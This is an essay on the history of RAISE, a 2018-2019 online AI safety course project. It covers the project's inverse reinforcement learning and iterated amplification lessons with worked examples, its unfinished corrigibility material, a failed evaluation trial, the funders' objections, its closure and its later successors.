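"Multiple experimentation" presumably means watching the same person in several different environments. Suppose someone prefers B to A and A to C. An experimenter can offer a choice between A for certain and a gamble that gives B with probability *p* and C otherwise. If the person switches to the gamble when *p* passes 0.7, A is worth 0.7 on a scale where C is 0 and B is 1. Some ambiguity remains, because multiplying all the rewards by 100 changes none of the choices. A reward of 0 everywhere also fits, unless the experimenter assumes that the person isn't indifferent. The method also requires control over the person's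 surroundings, so it can't be used on a record of past behaviour.

Feature matching avoids the need to find the true reward. It describes behaviour by a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The expected total reward is then *w*·*μ*, where *w* holds the weights and *μ* the expected feature counts. Each count is the sum of a feature's values over time, usually with later steps discounted. According to a lecture from the University of Utah, a learner whose expected feature counts equal the expert's earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. A near match is also good enough. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 and no count is off by more than 0.1, the two expected rewards differ by at most 0.1.

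In Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, the learner guesses the weights, finds the best policy for them, compares that policy's feature counts with the expert's, adjusts the weights and repeats. According to a lecture from Brown University (2024), the guaranteed limit on the number of rounds grows in proportion to *k* log *k* for *k* features, so going from 10 features to 100 raises it twentyfold. In *IRL 3/8*, RAISE (2019) offered supplementary lessons on featurization and on support vector machines, which separate two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Abbeel and Ng's learner can use the same calculation to find weights that favour the expert over every policy tried so far, so *IRL 3/8* very likely taught their algorithm.

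The weak point is the choice of features. If the list leaves out pedestrians, matching the expert's counts guarantees nothing about how the policy treats them. Many policies can also share the same counts. For example, a driver who alternates between reckless speed and a crawl may have the same average speed as a steady driver.

Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, addresses the problem that many policies can match the expert's feature counts. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match those counts, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, because that one adds no further assumptions. In the simplest case, the probability of a path is then proportional to exp(*θ*·*f*), where *f* is the vector of the path's feature counts and *θ* is the vector of reward weights.

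If two paths have feature counts of 1 and 0 and *θ* = ln 3, the first gets a weight of exp(ln 3) = 3 and the second gets exp(0) = 1, so the person takes the first with a probability of 75 percent.

If a person takes the first path three times out of four, the learner infers that *θ* is ln 3, about 1.1. With a weight of 0, the person would take each path equally often, and with a weight of 100, they would almost never take the second. Rewards of 0, 1 and 100 all fitted equally well in the example of state B, but here each leads to a different prediction.

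The drawback is that the model relies on a strong assumption about how people make mistakes. The assumption, as stated in the Brown University slides, is that people are exponentially more likely to take paths with high reward. The slides also raise the question of whether this is reasonable. It plainly isn't for clumsy people, because the model infers the size of the reward from how consistently a person behaves. Someone who always takes the better path seems to have an infinitely strong preference, while someone who cares a great deal but is clumsy seems nearly indifferent.

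Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one. Suppose the learner considers *θ* = 0 and *θ* = ln 3 equally likely and then sees the person take the first path once. That choice had a probability of 50 percent under the first candidate and 75 percent under the second, so the learner now gives the candidates probabilities of 40 and 60 percent. Knowing how unsure it is about the reward can help a robot be careful, and the off-switch game in the pilot lesson depended on this kind of uncertainty. But in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote that the approach was difficult to scale and had worked only in relatively simple environments.

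Another objection, from a 2021 lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, is that the original Bayesian method compares single actions instead of whole paths and so favours paths with fewer branches. Suppose a fork leads to one path on the left and two on the right, all equally good. A model that divides the probability evenly at each fork gives the left path 1/2 and each of the others 1/4, whereas the maximum entropy formula gives each path 1/3.

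### Luck, questions and cooperation

The formula for paths goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person can stay put for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that pays +2 or −2 with equal probability. Both options average 0, so a sensible model should predict an even split. The path formula weights each outcome by the exponential of its reward, which gives the gamble 0.5*e*² + 0.5*e*⁻², or about 3.76, against 1 for staying put. It therefore predicts that the person will gamble 79 percent of the time, as though they had some control over the outcome.

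Maximum causal entropy IRL corrects this by letting each choice depend only on what the person has seen so far, while keeping the probabilities of chance events unchanged. It predicts the even split. RAISE was right to give the method a whole lesson. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL, and later versions could learn from images.

AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that most IRL algorithms assume one of three models of how people behave: they act optimally, they choose better actions more often (Boltzmann rationality), or they follow the causal entropy model. But the real connection between what people want and what they do can be very complicated. A learner with the wrong model can observe someone's behavior accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about what that person wants.

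Active reward learning lets the learner ask questions. In the example of state B, the learner could ask whether one step in B is worth a cost of 10. The answer would show whether the reward is 1 or 100, which further watching could not. Asking about a cost of 0.5 or 200 would be useless, because the answer would be the same for both rewards. In *IRL 6/8*, RAISE (2019) added a supplement on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty at each point. A learner can use one to find where it is least certain about the reward and ask about that point.

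Asking people to judge behaviour has since become more common in large systems than asking them to demonstrate it. *Alignment between human and agent* (2025) explains that judging takes less effort and so scales better. The paper adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots on people's ratings, usually uses such judgements.

In ordinary IRL, a robot watches an expert do a task as well as possible. In cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the person and the robot act in the same environment and both try to maximise the person's reward, which the robot doesn't know at first. This gives the person a reason to teach. An expert making coffee as fast as possible never shows the robot what to do when the milk has run out, but a person who wants the robot to learn may demonstrate that too. The robot also has a reason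 to ask questions and wait for guidance.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described cooperative IRL as a formal version of a class of "assistance games" and named the off-switch game as an example. Lesson 7 therefore covered the general theory behind the pilot lesson from a year earlier. A student who took both would have seen why the robot in the off-switch game is unsure about the person's preferences.

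The last lesson covered generative adversarial imitation learning, which imitates an expert without recovering an explicit reward. Many IRL algorithms are slow because they have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem every time they revise their estimate of the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's, and the other, the learner, is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its actions for the expert's. If an action makes up 30 percent of the expert's behaviour in some situation and 10 percent of the learner's, the best possible discriminator gives it a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75 percent chance of coming from the expert, and the reward pushes the learner to take it more often. Training succeeds when the discriminator can do no better than chance.

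This is efficient for copying behaviour, but it leaves no stated goal to inspect or to apply somewhere new. It was a slightly odd place to end a safety course, because the reason for studying IRL was to find out what people value. Still, the eight titles make a sensible sequence, and someone at RAISE had clearly thought about the order, since most lessons take up a difficulty that an earlier one left open.

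### The iterated distillation and amplification track

IDA is Christiano's scheme for training AI on tasks that people can neither do nor judge directly. *Amplifying AI training*, from OpenAI, gives the example of designing a complicated transit system. A person who knows roughly how to approach the task splits it into smaller questions, gives these to copies of the current AI and combines the answers. This step, called amplification, is slow but should achieve more than the AI or the person alone. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the person and the copies working together, but faster. This step is called distillation, in a sense unrelated to explaining papers. The process then repeats with the new AI as the helper. If the first AI can do an hour of human work and the person uses ten copies, the next can ideally do ten hours' worth and the one after that a hundred. Ajeya Cotra's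 *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) expresses the hope that the AI will stay aligned with the user's interests throughout. For that to happen, people must be able to split up hard tasks, and training must not introduce errors that build up over the rounds.

RAISE numbered the track in 14 parts and published it in four batches, all on schedule:

- 7 March: parts 1 to 4, the problem statement
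- 14 March: parts 5 to 8, on approval-directed agents, which do what their overseer would most approve of instead of pursuing a goal of their own
- 21 March: part 9, the scheme itself
- 28 March: parts 11 to 14, future directions

None of the titles includes part 10. According to *IDA 9/14*, the third batch had one lesson that combined Christiano's posts about the scheme, as well as the first of a series of videos, also on YouTube. That video may well have been part 10. This track therefore had some video at a time when the IRL lessons apparently had none.

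Christiano had already written the explanations for IDA and, as *IDA 1-4/14* acknowledged, allowed RAISE to use them, so Cunningham could concentrate on exercises and on fitting the text to the platform. For IRL, RAISE had to choose the papers, understand them, put them in order and write the explanations itself. Its staff could easily introduce mistakes, and they had no author available to correct them.

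RAISE's lessons on IDA may also have inherited the faults of the text they adapted. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) described Christiano's sequence as hard to understand and found no resource on IDA that was both easy and complete. Either RAISE's version hadn't solved the problem or it wasn't well enough known to be considered. Gleave and Toyer wrote their primer on IRL three years after RAISE's lessons, partly for people new to the field. This suggests that RAISE had correctly identified a gap in the explanations, and that researchers who knew the subject could be persuaded to fill it themselves.

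### The missing corrigibility lessons

In February 2019, RAISE named three topics for its main track: IRL, IDA and corrigibility. In the launch post later that month, it promised only IRL and IDA, and it never announced a new corrigibility lesson on LessWrong. Yet the volunteers had done the most work on corrigibility and had left draft scripts for several more lessons.

RAISE gave no reason for leaving them unfinished. The scripts were written for Miles to film, so a team that mostly wrote text would have had to rework them. Their quality was also uncertain. Alfrink shared the volunteers' files in the comments to *Raising funds to establish a new AI Safety charity*, but warned that they included pieces Alfrink hadn't read and didn't necessarily endorse. A new team may have found it easier to start on another subject than to check them all.

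## April to November 2019: the test, the loss of funding and what was left

In April 2019, while the IRL lessons were still coming out, RAISE ran a trial to see whether its course worked. One of its funders had set a deadline of one month. The trial gave no positive result, and in June RAISE blamed the design. There were few participants, and their results varied so much that any pattern would have been hard to see. RAISE had also tested participants' knowledge only after the lessons. In hindsight, it thought it should have tested them beforehand too, but it doubted this was possible in a month.

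RAISE did not report the scores or the number of participants, but a made-up example shows how a small trial can miss a real gain. Suppose ten people take the lessons, ten don't, and all twenty sit a test marked out of 100. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the lessons add 10. The gap between the two averages will still vary by about 9 points through luck (20 × √(1/10 + 1/10)), because one group may include a few more people who already know the subject. The difference would be statistically significant by the usual standard in fewer than one in five such trials.

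A test beforehand helps because it accounts for what people already knew. If it cut the unexplained spread in scores from 20 points to 12, the chance of detecting the gain would still rise to only about two in five. RAISE would have needed about 64 people in each group without the earlier test, or about 24 with it, to have a four-in-five chance. The groups in a large randomized trial start out nearly equal anyway, so the lack of an earlier test was probably a smaller problem than the shortage of participants.

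The result is therefore almost no evidence for or against the lessons. The course was also unfinished. Because RAISE delayed the fifth IRL lesson for the trial, participants probably saw at most the first half of that track.

In March, a content developer had said that students should end up almost as well off as if they had read the papers. The natural test would have been to give one group the lessons and another the papers, for the same number of hours. This would have measured students' understanding, but not whether the course produced researchers, which was RAISE's goal.

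RAISE admitted that it was "greatly unaware" of how much people were using the course, mostly because its software was too immature to provide the data. Teachers at Utrecht could follow their students' work on the same platform, but RAISE had scattered visitors instead of a class. It said that if it continued with the course, its first priority would be to find out how students were progressing through it.

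### Two refusals

Before the launch, Alfrink thought the best way to get funding was to build the course, make sure it was good and "let it advocate for itself". The risk was that funders might turn it down because of the course itself, which Alfrink couldn't dismiss as easily as doubts about an idea.

A major AI safety research organisation, which asked Alfrink not to name it, then declined to continue its experimental funding of RAISE. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTF Fund), a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, rejected a grant request. RAISE never said which funder had set the deadline for the trial, but it was probably the research organisation, the only one of the two that Alfrink described as having supported the project. If so, the trial may have influenced the organisation's decision, but Alfrink's account of the closure doesn't mention the trial.

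The doubts at the Long-Term Future Fund probably came before the trial. Robert Miles had asked the fund in an earlier round for money to make videos for RAISE. In the fund's grant recommendations for its April round (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), Oliver Habryka, a member of the fund, was sceptical of the product RAISE was developing and thought Miles had better things to do than work on it. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives 21 March as the payout date for the April round.

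In the same round, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended grants for other ways into the field. It recommended $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, where groups of newcomers worked on small research projects with advice from experts. The applicant was Johannes Heidecke, one of the five people who ran RAISE in early 2018. It also recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner (TurnTrout), whose studies a commenter had compared with RAISE's prerequisites. The fund explained that Habryka admired how Turner had begun working on open problems long before finishing the mathematics that people usually recommend. Habryka doubted that Turner's research would lead to much, but he backed Turner's approach.

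RAISE used nearly the reverse order, with students learning the mathematics, then studying the papers, and then perhaps trying a problem. RAISE had once planned to include open problems in its assignments, which would have been closer to what Habryka wanted.

### The consulting plan

Alfrink asked one of the fund's grantmakers what version of RAISE they would fund. According to Alfrink's summary in June, the grantmaker thought that improving the route into AI safety was important but hard, and that an online course was simply the first idea that sounded good. The grantmaker also thought that the course would work only by luck, and that somebody should think about the bigger picture first.

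RAISE concluded that it had been wrong to assume it needed concrete results to be taken seriously. It announced that it would stop building the course and spend the next year on research and management consulting for AI safety education. It argued that effective altruism lacked a management layer, because few people were making plans that covered more than one organisation and telling others what to do. RAISE had counted 30 organisations involved in AI safety, some of which didn't know about each other.

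With enough money, the new RAISE would have spent its first six months interviewing employers about what they looked for and studying how existing researchers had got started. It would have advised grantmakers, students and entrepreneurs, helped research organisations recruit, and published essays and wiki pages.

Habryka, who was very likely the funder RAISE was referring to, replied that the plan was almost the opposite of his advice. He had recommended that RAISE work out its own picture, or "internal model", of what a good outcome from AI would depend on, whereas the plan was to tell other people what to do. One of his biggest concerns about the course had been that RAISE was trying far too early to tell people exactly what to learn, without first understanding the problems itself, and he thought consulting might be even worse.

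Habryka also quoted a warning against choosing coordination on the grounds that technical work seems too hard. The reasons given were that coordination takes just as much specialist knowledge and that every failed attempt to rally people makes the next one harder.

The misunderstanding was an easy one to make, since both versions begin with somebody stepping back to think. But Habryka was right about the plan, because a team that had struggled to find experts for its lessons had no obvious authority to advise those experts' employers.

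Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, questioned the advice, suggesting that perhaps nobody knew what had to happen for AI risk to go well, even people who had thought about it for years. Wei Dai asked whether RAISE was supposed to solve this problem, just think about it more, or learn the answer from someone else. Habryka said RAISE should mostly think about it more, which would include learning from others. He added that the criticism was more about RAISE's intentions than its knowledge, and distinguished being curious about a problem from trying to look as though one was working on it.

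Dai answered that this made the advice risky. If RAISE's intentions were the problem, it could switch to appearing to build models, which outsiders would find harder to detect because there is no quick way to test whether such a model is any good. Dai suggested giving RAISE concrete short-term projects instead.

This is a strong reply, because a teacher can find out within a week that a bad lesson confuses students, while a bad theory of what the field needs can persist for years. But Habryka's point about the course still stands, because a team can find out that its lessons are clear without learning whether it chose the right subject.

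Another reader, unconvinced by the plan, copied it into a shared document and commented throughout. RAISE then added a notice to the post saying that the plan had received "sizable criticism" and that a revision was in progress. RAISE had closed all its projects by 17 July, when it posted the map of the prerequisites, so the consulting work never really began.

### The post-mortem

Alfrink published a post-mortem in November 2019, after coming to terms with the closure. Alfrink wrote that the fund had strongly agreed with RAISE's vision but thought the core product wasn't coming together well enough to justify more work. The fund had also tentatively offered Alfrink a personal grant to step back and work out what AI safety needed, which Alfrink declined for career reasons. RAISE had run out of money, and Alfrink had come to think it less important and was "also quite tired".

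Much of the post-mortem is about the project's weak starting position. Alfrink had 10 to 15 hours a week for it, no dedicated co-founder, no connections to funders and little technical understanding of AI safety, and in hindsight called the attempt "downright quixotic". When a reader asked why it had seemed a good idea, Alfrink mentioned a visit to Berkeley, where people were discussing a prediction that the singularity was only 15 years away. (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms the world in ways no one can predict.) Alfrink had felt there was no choice but to act. The project had also started small, and each expansion had seemed reasonable at the time.

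Alfrink's main conclusions were to find money and expertise before starting and not to rely on volunteers, most of whom had never turned up consistently. Paid staff solved that problem, but the constant search for money to pay them took up time that Alfrink could have spent reviewing lessons.

Alfrink also wished that RAISE had consulted insiders more. A fairly successful researcher had explained that they would be glad to help, because an hour spent advising someone is probably worthwhile if it doubles the value of that person's next hundred hours. RAISE had asked researchers which topics to cover, but it seems not to have asked until much later whether a course was the right thing to build.

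One insider told RAISE that the field needed to grow in quality more than in numbers, because there was already a lot of poor research and making a research-level understanding easier to reach wouldn't improve it. This is a serious objection to a course that measures its success by the number of new researchers. It is less convincing against clear explanations, which also help people who would have become good researchers anyway. Spending months hunting for the right papers shows persistence, but a researcher needs other qualities too.

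When someone later asked online why people had doubted RAISE, the answers were mostly about the team and the choice of material. One respondent thought people without research experience had taught the obvious things instead of the useful ones. Another had notes from the time describing the team as inexperienced for such a difficult project. Peter McCluskey expected the most valuable contributions to come from people who ask entirely new questions, a skill that is hard to teach.

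Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, fully supported making it easier for newcomers to get up to speed. Shah was less keen on courses in mathematics, which already existed, and distinguished mathematical knowledge, such as knowing Pythagoras's theorem, from mathematical thinking, such as being able to prove it from first principles. Shah considered only the latter extremely useful. This view counts against much of the prerequisites track, but not its early lessons on proof.

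### What remained

Alfrink left the course material online in November 2019, told readers to feel free to use it, and invited anyone who wanted to resume production to get in touch. Nobody seems to have done so. The mathematics is least at risk of being lost, because the whole curriculum is in the July 2019 LessWrong post. Christiano's original posts contain most of the text of the IDA track. The IRL lessons would be the greatest loss, since RAISE wrote them and put them behind a login. It is uncertain whether anyone can still open them in 2026, and there seems to be no public copy.

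The old addresses no longer lead to the course. The wiki page by Roy and colleagues now has a notice that RAISE's founder has stopped updating it, with a link to an "updated page" on AI Safety Camp's website. The domain in RAISE's 2019 email address now belongs to Stampy's AI Safety Info, an interactive Q&A about existential risk from AI.

Miles started that project too. It had 280 answers online at its soft launch, after two "Distillation Fellowships" in which a small team of paid editors spent three months improving the material. RAISE's idea of paying people to explain the field therefore continued at its old web address, though in much shorter pieces than a course.

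Miles had meanwhile received $39,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to make videos about AI alignment. The Fund noted that videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, and that Miles had coined the term "corrigibility", the subject of RAISE's pilot lesson. The grant left Miles free to continue with RAISE, but RAISE ceased to exist within a few months.

### Existing readings or new ones

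In the note of November 2021, Alfrink wrote that the Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals course was promising because it used existing readings. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) describes eight weeks of readings followed by a project, with about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the most recent round. Participants met in groups of four to six for an hour and a half each week. The course covered both IRL and iterated amplification through other people's texts, which suggests that RAISE had chosen reasonable subjects and could have avoided a lot of writing. But RAISE couldn't have assembled the same course in 2018, because 19 of the 27 core readings with dates in the outline's seven main weeks are from 2019 or later. The Cambridge course also had a designer who worked in the field, Richard Ngo, and enough facilitators to give each group its own.

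BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that one of the Cambridge organisers co-founded, still builds its courses around other people's texts. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes (2026) invites local groups to reuse the reading lists and exercises, but warns that BlueDot doesn't own many of the linked resources. Courses built on borrowed texts still take a lot of work and money. Each unit of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* has two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion that an expert leads for about eight people, and the organisation has raised $71 million in total. For the redesign described in BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* (2025), staff interviewed more than 50 experts and began hiring specialists to design the courses. Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) instead wrote new material, *AI Safety Atlas*, a nine-chapter textbook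 that includes IRL and iterated amplification, with support from a research centre and money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. ENAIS (2025), a European AI safety network, adopted it for the technical half of a course with weekly groups, whose earlier rounds had a completion rate of 63 percent. Alfrink's explanation accounts well for RAISE's slowness, but the Atlas suggests that a team with secure funding and expert advisers could have written its own course and finished it.
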